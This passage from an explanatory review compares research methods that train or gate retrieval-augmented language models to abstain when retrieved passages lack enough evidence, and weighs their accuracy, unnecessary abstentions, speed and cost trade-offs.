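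If the margin is 1, for example, a C1 score of −0.4 gets a penalty of 0.6 in each of the first two terms, even though the model already favours abstaining. Each term can have its own margin, and training minimises a weighted sum of the penalties.

Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and compared it with three alternatives built from the same questions. The first was trained only on C2 and C3. The token-level method trained the model to output a rejection token for C0 and C1, and used that token's probability while generating answers. The question-level method trained the model to label each example "sure" or "unsure".

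| Measure | Boundary training | Answers only | Token-level | Question-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains at C0 and C1 | 93.4% | 0% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| Favours answering at C2 | 83.3% | 100% | 93.0% | 57.0% |
| Still favours answering at C3 | 71.9% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 45.6% |
| First favours answering at C2 | 80.7% | 0% | 78.1% | 41.2% |
| Word overlap with right answer, ordinary questions (F1) | 58.4 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
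| Abstains on ordinary answerable questions | 23.4% | 0% | 23.6% | 24.7% |
| Unsupported answers, separate unanswerable questions | 9.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 16.3% |

The main claim rests on the fourth row, where boundary training beats the token-level method by 2.6 points. The second and fourth rows together show how the errors differ. The boundary-trained model favoured answering at C2 but also too early in 2.6% of chains (83.3 − 80.7), against 14.9% for the token-level method. However, it failed to favour answering at C2 in 16.7% of chains, against 7.0%. Much of the improvement is therefore a shift towards caution, with fewer early answers but more unnecessary abstentions.

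Its answers were also less stable. With redundant text added, the token-level method did better by 18.5 points, which matters because real searches often return extra passages. One small model, one training run and a small lead are not enough to show that the additional penalties help. Training on examples of insufficient evidence clearly helps, since the model trained without them gave unsupported answers to 77.8% of the unanswerable questions.

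The method gave unsupported answers to 18.0% of unanswerable questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 5.6% from HotpotQA and 4.2% from MuSiQue. Sato and colleagues attribute these errors to passages that mention the right people but lack the bridge fact. The training data may also contribute. If the check for leaks rejected every C1 context containing the answer's wording, the model was never trained on passages that contain the end of a chain but not its middle.

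### Combining a sufficiency label with confidence

Training has to be repeated for each new model, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that later training for reasoning can make a model less likely to abstain. A separate checker avoids both problems and can work with a closed model.

Abstaining whenever a checker labels the passages insufficient would discard the answers that a model gets right from memory. Joren and colleagues instead combine the label with the model's confidence in its answer, a method they call selective generation. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, uses both signals to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong, and the system abstains when this estimate exceeds a threshold.

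With weights invented for illustration, the estimated chance of error might be σ(2 − *S* − 3*P*), where *S* is 1 for sufficient passages and 0 otherwise, *P* is the model's confidence, and σ converts the total into a probability. At 70% confidence, the estimate is 25% with sufficient passages and 48% with insufficient ones. With a threshold of 40%, the system would answer only in the first case. But at 95% confidence, the estimate with insufficient passages is 30%, so the system would still give an answer that the model seems to have memorized. Moving the threshold changes the balance between coverage and selective accuracy without retraining.

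Joren and colleagues compared combining the sufficiency label with confidence against using confidence alone, and report gains of 2–10% in selective accuracy. On HotpotQA, Gemma 27B gained over 10% when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue because the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. It was right on only 18.4% of those questions and often failed even with sufficient passages. Joren and colleagues think its confidence already identified most of the errors that could be predicted.

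This method improves the choice of which answers to show, but the model must still generate every answer before rating it. The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, which splits long passages into chunks and accepts them if any one chunk is sufficient. It can therefore wrongly reject passages when the facts needed for an answer are spread over several chunks.

### A small scorer that runs before the model

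RINSE, the scorer that Chen and colleagues built, uses only the question and the passages, and runs before the main model writes anything. It combines three readers, one for each way in which they think evidence falls short:

- **The content reader** checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It cuts the question into overlapping windows of four tokens and finds the passage that best matches each window, using both shared words and a small model that rates relevance.
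- **The span reader** looks for text that could be an answer. A model with 125 million parameters compares the best candidate in each passage with the option "no answer", and the reader keeps the largest margin.
- **The latent reader** considers passages together. Qwen2.5-1.5B processes the question and the five most relevant passages, and the reader measures how far its activations point in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient examples in other datasets. It works much like a probe.

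Raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages. The span reader keeps its highest margin, for instance, and 50 passages offer more chances of a high margin than five. RINSE corrects for this before adding the scores:

score = Σ (*h* − *c*(*n*) − *μ*)/*σ*

Here, *h* is a reader's raw score, *c*(*n*) is the score expected for a set of *n* passages, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data. For example, if a reader's raw score is 7, the expected score is 5, *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 4, that reader contributes 0.5. All three readers have equal weight.

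For each test dataset, Chen and colleagues fitted RINSE's content reader, latent direction and corrections on other datasets. RINSE's pairwise accuracy averaged 0.837, and it took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. Average accuracy fell to 0.817 without the latent reader, 0.799 without the span reader and 0.779 without the content reader. On NeoQA, the content reader scored higher alone (0.799) than with the other readers (0.773), because the span reader can still find plausible answers in an article with the key fact removed.

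Some of this accuracy probably comes from shortcuts, because the content reader resembles the word-coverage cue that nearly solves the HotpotQA pairs. On the four sets of pairs matched on one cue, RINSE averaged 0.757, still ahead of GPT-6 Luna's 0.695. On passages from real searches, it averaged 0.813. Adding 20 unrelated passages to both halves of each pair lowered RINSE's accuracy from 0.847 to 0.804 on average, and from 0.925 to 0.790 on IIRC.

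### What the gate is worth

Chen and colleagues then used RINSE to decide whether to call each of the 12 open models from their abstention test. If the score was below a threshold, the system didn't call the model. The average rate of answering on insufficient evidence fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the rate on sufficient evidence also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

The gate therefore stopped about a fifth of the answers given on insufficient evidence and a tenth of those given on sufficient evidence. This is a much weaker result than a pairwise accuracy of 0.837 suggests, because a gate must apply the same threshold to every question.

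Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer and on how often searches fail. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Suppose also that every answer on sufficient evidence is right and every answer on insufficient evidence is wrong. Out of 100 questions, the system would score:

| Questions with insufficient evidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Without the gate | With the gate | Change |
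|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 4 | −84.2 | −63.1 | +21.1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 18.0 | 21.8 | +3.8 |

When half the questions have insufficient evidence, the gate helps if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.62 points. When only a fifth do, the penalty has to exceed about 2.5 points, because the gate prevents fewer errors and withholds more right answers. In the second row, the gate improves the score by 21.1 points, but the result is still below the 0 that a system would score by abstaining on everything. With that penalty, a developer would need a stricter threshold or a better model.

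These figures change when the model also draws on its memory. If 30% of its answers on insufficient evidence were right and 15% of those on sufficient evidence were wrong, the break-even penalty with an even split between the two kinds of evidence would rise from 0.62 to about 1.05 points. This calculation assumes a policy of "answer if you can".

Choosing a better model can matter more than adding the gate. Without the gate, Phi-4 answered 40.0% of the insufficient examples and 81.7% of the sufficient ones, both better than the average for the 12 models with the gate. The gate might improve Phi-4 further, but Chen and colleagues report gated results only as an average.

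The gate also cut the time spent generating answers by 13.3%. If that figure excludes RINSE's own running time, typically 36.5 milliseconds, the gate saves time overall only when an answer takes more than about 270 milliseconds to generate. The models in this test took between 92 and 855 milliseconds for their short answers, so the gate would slow down the fastest of them. It would save more time in systems that write long answers.
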